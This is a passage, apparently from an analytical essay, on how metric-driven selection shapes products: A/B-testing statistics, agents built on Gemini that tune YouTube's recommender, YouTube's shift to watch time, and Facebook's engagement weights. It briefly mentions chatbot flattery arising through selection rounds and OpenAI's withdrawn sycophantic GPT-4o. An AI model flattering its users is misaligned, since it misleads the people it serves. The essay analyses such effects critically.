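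$$\text{false share} = \frac{0.025\,\pi}{0.025\,\pi + \text{power}\times(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of ideas that have no effect. With only 20% power, the tests find 20 good ideas alongside the same 22.5 false ones, and more than half of the winners are worthless. The calculation assumes that failed ideas do nothing. Some of them actually do harm, and these are less likely to win by chance, so the true share of false winners may be somewhat lower.

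Even a genuine winner usually looks better in the test than it is. An idea passes only if its measured lift is high, so some good ideas fail through bad luck, and those that pass have had good luck on average. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. At 80% statistical power, it inflates the average measured lift of genuine winners by about 12%, and the inflation grows quickly as power falls.

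Kohavi and his co-authors examined an extreme case in 2026. Biswas, Abell and Chacko had reported in 2023 that rounding the corners of a website's buttons and similar elements raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. The new tests, on three websites with about 2.9 million, 2.2 million and 1.9 million users, found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%. The combined estimate was 0.21%, which could still be due to chance. If the true effect had been 2%, the original test would have had a 3% chance of detecting it, and statistically significant increases would have averaged about 28 times the true effect.

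For these reasons, a company that adds up the measured lifts of everything it launched will overestimate its total gain. Suppose each of the 100 good ideas truly adds 0.3%. With 80% power, the measured lifts of all the winners, true and false, add up to about 33%, but the real gains add up to 24%. With 20% power, the measured total is 28% and the real one is 6%. A lift may also fade or change sign after the test, and the benefits of two changes may partly overlap. The safest way to measure a programme's total effect is to keep some users on the old version throughout and compare them with everyone else at the end.

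In a selection loop, a change that only appeared to raise the metric still goes live, along with any side effects. The total of the measured lifts therefore overstates how much the metric has improved, and it does not reliably measure how much else has changed.

### Agents that propose and test the changes

For most of the history of A/B testing, people had to think up each change and write the code for it. At YouTube, language-model agents now do much of this. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that are built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and share a journal of past experiments and their results.

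One agent runs every five minutes. It proposes a change to the ranking model, writes the code, starts a training job and scores the result on logged data. Depending on its prompt, it focuses on the training algorithm, the network's architecture or the reward. The other agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates, sends the most promising to live A/B tests, and stops the tests of those that are doing worse than the others.

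Changes to the reward affect what the feed selects most directly. YouTube trains this ranking model by reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of an ordering of videos, and the reward defines that value. The agent searches viewing logs for patterns, such as whether videos that people share also get longer watch times, then rewrites the reward to use them. It judges the new reward by how well the model's predictions match some desired behaviour, such as long watches. It can't use the model's training error, because an easier target always gives a smaller error. The best reward it found multiplied the old formula by a new factor for whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site.

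Wang and colleagues report nine improvements that agents made to two parts of YouTube. Six produced statistically significant lifts of 0.03% to 0.08% each across YouTube. On average, the agents' improvements did better on this measure than 64% of the launches engineers had made by hand in the previous six months. The winner's curse applies here too, since the nine were the best performers among many options, including hundreds for the architecture alone.

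The larger change is in the number of experiments. The team ran between one and ten a week by hand, and runs on the order of 100 with the agents. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months. In one case, engineers had spent several months trying to tune the reward to improve both YouTube as a whole and the relevant part of the site. The agents found a suitable combination of four settings in two weeks.

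These agents aim their proposals at improving the metric. They must give a reason for each one, and they rely heavily on past results. In a test of seven versions of the system, the one without the journal did worst. A smaller Gemini model also did much worse than the main one, so newer models may well propose better changes. The agents tended to propose tiny adjustments, such as trying a learning rate of 0.11 after 0.1, until the developers told them to balance safe changes with bolder ones.

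People still supply the initial research idea and review the results of the live tests. Someone must also choose the metrics and rank them by importance. The published prompt for the daily agent sets limits, such as a maximum 1% rise in a certain metric. Apart from such limits, the prompts contain only questions about the metrics. A language model could probably list several ways a new reward might affect viewers over a year, but these prompts don't include an instruction to do so.

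*EvoRec* (2026) goes further by proposing four agents that research, code and coordinate changes to a recommender, and periodically distil the lessons into a library of skills. It claims that the model improves continuously "without human intervention", but a person still has to decide what counts as improvement before such a system can start.

Agents also can't make users respond faster. Wang and colleagues put the delay before a live result at days or weeks, and generating ideas faster doesn't shorten it. If a company divides the same users among ten times as many tests, each test has less statistical power and a larger share of its apparent winners are false. The company can avoid this by putting each user in many tests at once, as large companies commonly do, but then it has to assume that the changes don't interfere with one another.

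### Natural selection and deliberate design

Counting bits gives a rough idea of the speed of natural selection, the best-known selection loop. Suppose each pair of birds has eight young and two survive to breed. Selecting a quarter of the young supplies at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits per generation, and in practice less, because many of the others die through bad luck.

An A/B test usually supplies much less than its maximum of one bit, because most ideas fail. With Airbnb's 8% success rate and 80% power, learning whether an idea won its test yields about 0.21 bits about whether it works. At that rate, 250 tests would yield about 53 bits in a year and a half. Birds that breed once a year would get at most 3 bits in the same time.

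The comparison understates the strength of natural selection, because selection's bits can be spread over many genes at once. Shifting a gene variant from 50% of the population to 51% takes about 0.0003 bits, so a single bit could shift around 3,500 independent genes by one percentage point each. An A/B test produces one result for a whole package of changes. Retraining is more like natural selection in this respect, since each round slightly adjusts a huge number of parameters.

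Natural selection and selection by metric also act on different things. Every effect that a gene has on its carrier's survival and reproduction counts towards fitness, so a trait that seriously harms its carrier will usually disappear even if it brings some other advantage. A metric covers only what the company logs. If a change raises watch time but makes viewers sleep less, the lost sleep doesn't count against the change unless viewers respond by watching less. Natural selection has a similar gap when a trait harms others, as when a parasite harms its host.

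Counting rounds can mislead even more than counting bits, because a training round may change the model only slightly, and the developers decide how large each step is. At one version every five hours, Composer could go through about 1,750 rounds in a year, while people would need over 40,000 years to go through as many generations, at 25 years each.

A designer can change a chatbot's behavior without running any rounds. Someone who wants it to flatter more can add a sentence to the instructions it receives before each conversation, and might get in an afternoon what the invented loop took twenty rounds to produce. Cursor's developers intervened similarly when they changed Composer's reward, which removed an incentive that had been building up over successive rounds.

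But changing behaviour quickly is easier than improving it. Engineers deliberately designed most of the ideas behind the success rates above, presumably expecting them to work, yet between two-thirds and nine-tenths of those ideas failed. For example, a designer can reliably make buttons round but still be wrong about whether people will click on them more. Testing helps by discarding the failures, so much of companies' progress comes from deliberate changes that survived selection.

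Users may not notice the difference in speed, because a company can run many rounds of selection internally and release the accumulated result in one update. To users, that change is as abrupt as one a designer decided on. In April 2025, OpenAI released and withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within four days.

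## What happened when YouTube ranked videos by watch time?

In early 2011, the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations at YouTube, where the team cared most about views. Engineers used machine learning to maximise clicks, and views surged. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* recounts that this felt like a success until the team studied how people used the site. Users often hopped quickly from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones.

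Viewers see little besides a video's thumbnail and title before they click, so ranking by clicks mostly selects thumbnails and titles. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. One has a misleading thumbnail that attracts 80 clicks, but those viewers leave after six seconds. The other attracts 20 clicks, and its viewers stay for five minutes on average. Under click ranking, the misleading video ranks higher, with four times as many clicks, although people watch it for only 8 minutes in total and the other for 100.

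### Thumbnails and the reply girls

Goodrow described a case like this to WNYC Studios. The thumbnail shows a boxer at the moment of a knockout, but the video contains only someone talking about the match.

The creators best known for exploiting clicks were the "reply girls", a group of young women who posted responses to popular videos in early 2012. Their thumbnails showed their cleavage, and the videos had almost no content. They did well in the list of related videos that YouTube showed beside the one a user was watching. The Daily Dot reported that most viewers left within seconds of clicking. One prominent reply girl called the whole thing a prank, but the ranking rewarded her for the clicks regardless of her reasons.

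After an earlier change to suggested videos, a YouTube employee acknowledged that some of the site's partners had lost a significant number of views. The creator blog Will Video for Food quoted his explanation and also concluded that sexy thumbnails were as important as ever.

### From views to viewing time

On 1 March 2012, the Daily Dot reported that YouTube planned to treat the reply girls' videos as spam and change how it ranked related videos. By 14 March, it had reported on the new ranking, which favoured videos that led to long viewing sessions over those that only attracted clicks. YouTube began ranking search results by watch time as well in October, according to The Next Web's *YouTube Search now ranks videos according to time spent watching* (2012).

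YouTube gave its reasons that August in a post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Its viewers watched more than 4 billion hours a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day, so the company saw plenty of room to grow. It took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and expected it to create more opportunities for revenue.

This reasoning is weakest where it assumes that longer viewing means happier viewers. Ranking by watch time helps filter out videos with misleading thumbnails, because people soon leave a video that isn't what they expected. But it can also promote a video that keeps someone up until two in the morning and leaves them wishing they had gone to bed.

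YouTube reported that total watch time rose immediately and kept rising as it made further adjustments. It summed up the effect as "less clicking, more watching", and repeated the phrase when it announced the search results in October. Lee, who spoke for the company to Digital Trends, recalled partners asking why their view counts had fallen, and added that some of them had been gaming the system. Neither YouTube, in its posts, nor Lee gave figures for the drop in views or the rise in watch time.

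The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction* reports that the company also set what it called a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. Four billion hours a month is about 130 million a day, so viewing had to reach about seven and a half times that level. At 0.3% per successful launch, that would take about 670 successes, if their benefits didn't overlap. A company that runs thousands of tests might conceivably manage this, but new viewers also add hours regardless of the ranking, so total viewing is a poor measure of how strongly the ranking was selecting.

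### How the ranking model learned watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described a system in which one neural network found candidate videos and another ranked them. The ranking network learned to predict expected watch time through a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

Ordinary logistic regression would learn the odds of a click, which are the number of impressions that led to a click divided by the number that did not. An impression is one occasion on which the system shows someone the video. For the video that got 20 clicks from 1,000 impressions, the odds are 20/980, or about 0.02. YouTube's engineers instead weighted each clicked impression by the time the viewer spent watching and gave each unclicked impression a weight of 1. With time in minutes, a five-minute view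 counts as much in training as five one-minute views. The learned odds become

$$\text{odds} = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k} = \frac{20 \times 5}{1000-20} = \frac{100}{980} \approx 0.102$$

where $N$ is the number of impressions, $k$ is the number of clicks and $T_i$ is the time watched after the $i$-th click. The true average is 100 minutes over 1,000 impressions, or 0.100 minutes, so the approximation is 2% too high. The misleading video gets 8/920, or about 0.009. It had four times as many clicks as the other video, but its score is now only about a twelfth as high.

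As in any logistic regression, the network outputs the logarithm of the odds. To rank videos for a user, the system takes the exponential of that output to get the odds, which it uses as the predicted watch time.

The approximation depends on clicks being rare. The blogger srome, in *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, rewrites the odds as the true average multiplied by

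$$\frac{1}{1-k/N}$$

and checks the result by simulation. With a click rate of 0.1%, the method came within about 0.1% of the true average. With a click rate of 50%, it gave 12.6 when the true average was 6.3.

At such high rates the error can put videos in the wrong order. If half the impressions of a video lead to a click and those viewers stay for four minutes, its average watch time is 2.0 minutes per impression, but its score is 4.0. Another video, with a 30% click rate and eight-minute views, averages 2.4 minutes but scores only 3.4, so it ranks lower. The error always favours the video with the higher click rate, though it hardly matters when click rates are a few per cent.

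Even a perfect version of this formula would count five minutes that a viewer regretted the same as five that they were glad of. It also counts only the time people spend on the video itself, although YouTube's stated aim in 2012 had included the views that followed.

### How quickly creators adapted

On 19 March 2012, five days after the Daily Dot's report, the marketing agency Bounteous published *3 Ways To Take Advantage Of The YouTube Algorithm Change*, a guide to increasing viewing time. The agency told creators that the total number of seconds watched mattered, regardless of a video's length. It also told them to keep working on thumbnails, because clicks still had some influence.

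The new ranking also did not get rid of the reply girls for long. The Daily Dot reported on 30 April, about seven weeks after the change, that they had returned, and on 8 May that they were still finding ways to manipulate the system.

By August, some creators were trying shorter videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of each one, while others were trying longer videos, hoping to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that changing the length might well not work, because the company was trying to reward a video's contribution to the whole viewing session.

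Suppose viewers watch 30% of a 20-minute video and 90% of a 4-minute one. If only time on the video itself counts, as Bounteous described the rule, the long video ranks higher, with 6 minutes to the short one's 3.6. But if later viewing also counts, and viewers of the short video tend to watch two more three-minute videos while viewers of the long one leave the site, the short video should rank higher, with a session of 9.6 minutes. Lee similarly said that five two-minute clips could supply the same ten minutes of viewing as one longer video.

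At this stage creators were partly guessing. YouTube offered a downloadable report of time watched, but until October it didn't include the figures in Analytics, where creators check how their videos are doing. After that they could compare formats by watch time as easily as by views.

According to the anonymous guide ViewsGrowth, creators then made longer videos, with chapters, story arcs and playlists designed for binge-watching. Many aimed for just over ten minutes, the length at which they could place adverts in the middle. The adverts gave them a reason to make longer videos even if the ranking had ignored length, so the trend can't all be attributed to watch time. ViewsGrowth doesn't measure how much the typical length changed, so the evidence that creators adapted quickly is much better than the evidence of how much they adapted.

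Google's researchers presented the watch-time paper in September 2016, and five months later the trade site Tubefilter explained its ranking method to creators in the second part of *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017). This made creators' variation less blind in Heylighen's sense, since they could now aim directly at the score, as product engineers did.

Misleading thumbnails still work at times. Android Authority reported that many users complained about a 16-second video that kept appearing in their recommendations. Its thumbnail was an AI-generated image of topless women, but the video showed nothing of the kind. A 16-second video can collect very little watch time per view, which suggests that clicks or some other response can still get a video widely recommended.

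### Longer foresight and a deliberate cut

More recent ranking at YouTube looks beyond the next video. The model whose reward Wang and colleagues' agents rewrite estimates the long-term value of an ordering of videos. A common way to define long-term value is to add up future rewards and count later ones for less:

$$V = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_0$ is the immediate reward, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards at later steps, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the reward is minutes watched and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a 10-minute video after which the user leaves is worth 10. A 6-minute video that leads to two more of 5 minutes each is worth 6 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 14.55. A model that predicts only the next view would choose the 10-minute video, while one that estimates long-term value would choose the 6-minute one.

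This model accounts for later effects that a model predicting only the next response would miss, but only if the reward counts them.

In 2019, people at YouTube also intervened directly, changing the recommender to reduce the spread of "borderline content and harmful misinformation". Borderline content comes close to breaking the site's rules without doing so. YouTube claimed that the changes cut watch time of this material by 50–70% (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*).

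YouTube reported the figure itself, and it depends on what the company counted as borderline. If it is even roughly right, a deliberate decision changed one kind of viewing much more than a typical launch changes a metric, and anyone studying the recommender after 2019 is seeing the effects of both that decision and selection.

### Did the recommender radicalise its viewers?

A prominent claim is that YouTube's recommendations led viewers towards extreme politics. Studies have reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things. Audits, in which bots or people choose videos by fixed rules while researchers record what YouTube recommends, found that blindly following the recommendations led to ideologically biased ones. Panel studies, which track what real users watch over many months, found that viewing of radical content did not rise on average, either over time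 or during a session, and that it was closely correlated with what the same people consumed elsewhere.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave bots the viewing histories of real people. They wanted to learn both what YouTube recommended, which a panel study cannot show, and what a real viewer would otherwise have watched, which an audit cannot show. From the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, collected between October 2021 and December 2022, they selected 125 histories, 32 from viewers of mostly centrist news and 93 from viewers of far-right material. Far-right histories made up only about 1% of the full sample, so a random selection would have contained almost none.

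For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about their tastes. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had chosen. The other three followed rules instead: one always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar's first 30, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated the experiment between two and three times per history on average, for 1,304 runs in all.

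Each video received a partisanship score based on its channel, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08. The bots that copied real people watched more partisan videos than those that followed recommendations. The estimated baseline gap was 0.029 (about 0.4 standard deviations) for the top sidebar recommendation, 0.016 (about 0.2) for random sidebar choices and 0.047 (about 0.6) for the homepage. Each far-right video among the first 60 added another 0.002 or 0.003 to the gap. The gap did not change noticeably as the bots watched more videos. For centrist viewers, all four bots watched similar material. A further experiment with far-left viewers produced results similar to those for far-right viewers.

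A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube responds when a viewer's tastes change. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. About 30 videos after the switch, the sidebar looked like that of someone who had watched centrist material all along. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos when the experiment ended, 90 videos after the switch. Starting with 120 far-right videos instead of 30 slowed the homepage's response further but did not affect the sidebar's.

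This is strong evidence that YouTube in early 2023 was not generally pushing its existing viewers towards more partisan videos. We can learn less from it about earlier years. Nobody outside the company can rerun the recommender as it was before 2019, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues accept that the changes made that year may partly explain why their results differ from earlier claims. Their bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and their records did not cover phones.

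The experiment also cannot show what the same people would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything, because their histories include videos they reached through recommendations, and years of recommendations may have helped form their tastes. It compares following the recommender completely with using it as people normally do. It leaves out the creators' loop too, because every bot chose from a library that creators had already adapted to the ranking.

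The result is consistent with the general account of selection. By Price's equation, ranking on watch time makes a feed more extreme only if extreme videos hold viewers longer than other videos do. They may not for most viewers, and for the few who seek them out, YouTube's demotion of borderline content makes such videos less likely to be recommended.

### What came out in court

Much of the recent evidence about YouTube's aims comes from lawsuits over harm to young users. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and YouTube appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social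 media addiction*, 2026). The case concerned the products' overall design, including autoplay, and the finding of negligence does not measure how much the ranking changed anyone's viewing.

At the trial, Goodrow testified that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value. He said staff would regard endless scrolling as a failure of the recommendations, and pointed to the site's viewing timers and prompts to take a break. His statement is hard to reconcile with the billion-hour goal, or with the 2012 post telling creators that YouTube favoured videos that increased viewing time. It may better describe the current system, since YouTube has had more than a decade to change it.

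*YouTube* (2026), by the campaign group Tech Oversight, presents extracts from the court exhibits with hostile commentary. One extract, from a 2018 strategy document, estimates that about 10% of users aged 13 to 24, or 32 million people, habitually watched for more than two hours a day, and that about 7% of teenagers on YouTube watched past midnight on school nights. In a 2019 planning document, staff wrote that driving more frequent daily use was "not well aligned" with their efforts to improve digital wellbeing. In 2021, a wellbeing team said that it had looked into helping people who watched late at night, but that other projects promised a better return on investment.

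A 2024 draft on teenage viewers lists two main problems: recommendations of low-quality videos that can make unhealthy beliefs or behaviour seem normal, and long, unintended viewing that displaces sleep or time with friends. The product managers noted that concern about unintended viewing was strongest for short videos, because they lack depth and come in an endless feed. Creators in 2012 focused on the length of each video, but this concern is about how easily one video leads to the next, since even very short clips can fill an evening.

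Some of the most quotable extracts are weak evidence. In a 2012 email about an app for making videos, an employee wrote that the "goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction". John Harding, a YouTube vice-president, testified that the sentence made no sense in that context, as reported in Independent en Español's *Correo interno de YouTube sugiere que la plataforma buscaba generar “adicción”*. A Google spokesperson called the extracts hand-picked and said they misrepresented the company's work. A parent's letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a 2018 Google study on how YouTube's algorithms keep people hooked, but the quoted passage cites an outside publication, so it shows what Google's researchers had read and doesn't independently confirm how the ranking worked.

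The planning documents are more useful because the people writing them were describing choices between their own projects. They show that by 2018 and 2019 some employees had noticed side effects of heavy use and seen a conflict with the goal of more frequent visits. The company therefore could not claim ignorance of effects on teenagers' sleep, even if the ranking model didn't account for them. The extracts don't establish how much of the late-night viewing the ranking caused, since some teenagers would have stayed up with a different app or a television.

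Limits on viewing may still come from outside YouTube. Part of Meta's August 2026 settlement with 52 attorneys general depended on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, such as limiting daily screen time, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). An enforced daily limit would cap a young viewer's watch time no matter how well the ranking model predicted it.

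## What happened when Facebook ranked posts by comments, reshares and reactions?

Six years after YouTube replaced clicks with watch time, Facebook began to move away from time spent. Axios reported that the company would measure success by engagement, such as comments, rather than by time spent. Mosseri (2018), who ran News Feed, the part of Facebook where users spend most of their time, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed* that the aim was more connecting with people and less "consuming media in isolation".

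Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change was meant to improve users' well-being, citing research that passively watching video was worse for people than interacting with one another. The company also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported from internal documents that staff feared users might eventually leave altogether. A data scientist later admitted that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they concluded that video and other professionally produced content were probably part of the problem.

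On 11 January 2018, Facebook announced a new ranking based on meaningful social interactions (MSI), a weighted count of comments, reshares and reactions. Much of what outsiders know about this ranking comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021.

### How Facebook chose the points

Facebook settled on the goal in November 2017 and had a first version of the formula by the end of the year. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how staff chose the weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments. They used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting such feedback, and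 based a comment's weight partly on that prediction.

These were the points for the first half of 2018:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for an event reply, but the two accounts otherwise agree. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

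The formula scored comments regardless of what they meant. "I hope you feel better soon" and "You should be ashamed of yourself" were both long enough to earn 30 points. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, noted that the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The survey found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and the multipliers reflected that preference. It also found that many people didn't much value having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added could earn as many points as a comment.

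### A liked photograph and an angry argument

Suppose Facebook shows two posts to 1,000 people each. One is a photo of a newborn baby, and the other accuses a local mayor of lying.

| Response | Points each | Photograph | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 | 40 |
| "Love" reactions | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| "Angry" reactions | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 4 | 25 |
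| **All responses** | | **214** | **105** |
| **All points** | | **370** | **990** |

The accusation gets half as many responses as the photograph but 2.7 times as many points. The feed ranks posts by predicted responses, but if the predictions were accurate, the order would be the same. The accusation's advantage comes mostly from the argument in the comments, which accounts for 750 of its 990 points, while angry reactions account for 150.

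The multipliers for closeness could reverse the order. If friends respond to the photograph and only strangers respond to the accusation, the accusation falls to 297 points and ranks below the photograph. If the argument is among members of the same group, the accusation scores 495 and still ranks above the photograph. The formula therefore gave some protection against quarrels between strangers, but another part of the ranking weakened that protection.

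### Points from further down the chain

That part was "downstream MSI". It raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that other people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Facebook hasn't published the formula, but a simple version would add up the points from every stage of the chain:

$$m\,(1 + R + R^2 + \dots) = \frac{m}{1-R}$$

Here $m$ is the average number of points each viewer's own responses bring, and $R$ is the average number of new viewers each viewer brings by resharing. The sum is finite only if $R$ is below 1. For the accusation, $m$ is 0.99. One viewer in a hundred reshares it, so if each reshare reaches 50 people, $R$ is 0.5 and the total doubles to 1.98. The photograph stays at 0.37 because nobody reshares it. Even if all the responses to the accusation come from strangers, it now gets 0.59 points per viewer and outranks the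 photograph.

Small differences in how readily people reshare a post also change its points a great deal under such a formula. If 1.6% of viewers reshared the accusation instead of 1%, $R$ would be 0.8 and the chain would multiply its points by five. Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". By Price's equation, a ranking that gave more weight to reshares would show more of all three.

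Facebook tried to offset this by demoting posts that its software judged harmful, commonly by halving their scores. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but some scored as much as a billion. Halving a score of a billion still leaves 500 million, and it would take about 22 halvings to bring it down to the average.

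### The hours Facebook gave up

Zuckerberg said he expected the new ranking to reduce time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement, but to make the remaining time more valuable. Three weeks later, in its results for 2017, Facebook (2018) said changes it had made had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day.

That drop came before the new ranking, in the last quarter of 2017, after Facebook had started showing fewer viral videos. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) puts it at about 5% of all time on the site, which implies a total of about a billion hours a day. With 1.4 billion daily users, the drop was about two minutes a day each. Revenue for the quarter was 47% higher than a year earlier, so the company could easily afford the drop, although revenue might have grown faster without it.

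Accounts conflict on how MSI affected time spent. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on Facebook, but that comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to an internal note from November 2019 that Metz cites, MSI increased interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent looking at News Feed during 2018. Both accounts could be right if people spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook, but neither gives the size of the changes.

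In either case, executives had knowingly risked lowering one metric to raise another. They were acting as planners, since they expected more interaction to keep people on the platform, but they were less willing to lose users. In April 2018, Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it would combine MSI with more video. Early in 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits effectively. Facebook was treating the metric itself as a variant, keeping it undiluted only where it increased use.

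### How publishers and political parties adapted

A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the company had tested three versions of the scale on some users before launch. Publishers had little reason to adapt at that stage.

After the launch, they soon had a strong one. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 12% at ABC News, 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at the local news site Topix, compared with the previous six months. That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive material was spreading best and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of his examples was a BuzzFeed list mocking white people, which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacks on BuzzFeed or arguments about race. Even if every share had been without text and everyone involved had been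 a stranger, the launch weights would have given it up to

$$(13{,}000 \times 5 + 16{,}000 \times 30) \times 0.3 = 163{,}500$$

points, which is as many as it would get from 163,500 likes at full weight.

Facebook's data scientists took Peretti seriously, even though his lost traffic gave him a motive to complain. An internal memo of November 2018 reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. Its author checked 13 other popular publishers and sites, found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed, and predicted that some publishers would exploit it, harming their audience's well-being.

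Political parties adapted too. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what parties in several countries had told the company. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from an even split between positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Some European parties claimed to have shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

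The Polish party's shift quadrupled the odds that a post would be negative. In the invented chatbot loop, where each round multiplied the odds of flattery by 1.2, a change that large would take about eight rounds, but a social media manager can simply decide to make it. Parties saw which posts succeeded under Facebook's ranking and deliberately produced more of them. Some that had become much more negative told Facebook that they feared for democracy in the long run.

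These reports are good evidence that politicians believed the ranking rewarded attacks, but weaker evidence of how much it changed political debate. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that runs nasty campaigns has an interest in blaming Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz also cite the security firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. That period began with clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new ranking existed, so the dispute could explain much of the rise.

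Anger also attracted engagement before 2018. Nieman Lab (2021) mentions a 2017 report on how well highly political publishers provoked anger. A 2019 report found that the change to meaningful social interactions (MSI) had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

Users had already noticed a difference by then. In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had got worse. They found material shared by close friends and relatives more meaningful and trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, so the part of the design that favoured closeness appears to have worked. According to the documents, the harm from the weight on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

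### Four weights for an angry face

Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" to the like button in 2016. From 2017 it gave each reaction five times the weight of a like, on the theory that choosing an emoji showed a stronger response. It often set high weights on new features to get people to use them. In public it said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

Employees suspected early on that this might promote spam and clickbait. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and false health claims. That April, Facebook introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, though Merrill and Oremus found no record of how widely the company used it.

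In July, staff proposed giving several reactions no more weight than a like, or no weight at all. At the last minute, the company dropped a plan to apply this worldwide because some people were uneasy about treating one emotion differently from another. The idea of reducing the weight of anger came up again later in the year, and another employee suggested removing the button. The weights stayed the same until 2020, when further research showed that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts.

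The table applies each change to the two invented posts, leaving the points for likes, comments and reshares as they were at launch.

| Date | Weight of "angry" | Accusation | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 990 | 370 |
| 2018 | 4 | 960 | 360 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 885 | 335 |
| About 1 October 2020 | 0 | 840 | 340 |

The photograph's score rises slightly in the last row because Facebook raised "love" and "sad" to two points when it set "angry" to zero. In the planning document for that change, staff said they had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend publicly.

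After the cut to zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Merrill and Oremus don't report the size of the reductions. The unchanged activity suggests that Facebook could have made the cut earlier with little or no loss of activity.

The change may have had so little downside because "angry" clicks were relatively rare. In 2020, users clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. At five points each, the angry clicks would have supplied 2.1 billion points, less than 2% of the total for the three. Removing those points would hardly affect most posts but could greatly affect the few that depended on them.

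The accusation against the mayor keeps its lead over the photograph even when anger counts for nothing. With the final weights for reactions, the value of a significant comment would have to fall from 30 points to about 6 for the photograph to overtake it. For posts that start arguments, the weight on comments was probably more important than the weight on the angry face, though the angry face got much of the public attention.

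In the same revision, Facebook also stopped counting deleted comments and comments of a single character. Until then, a comment containing just a full stop had given a post as many points as 15 likes. The company was slower to act on live video, which it had given a weight as high as 600 to encourage people to broadcast. It capped that weight at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, although a document had already linked the high weight to the very rapid spread of several low-quality videos.

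### Removing the reshare term

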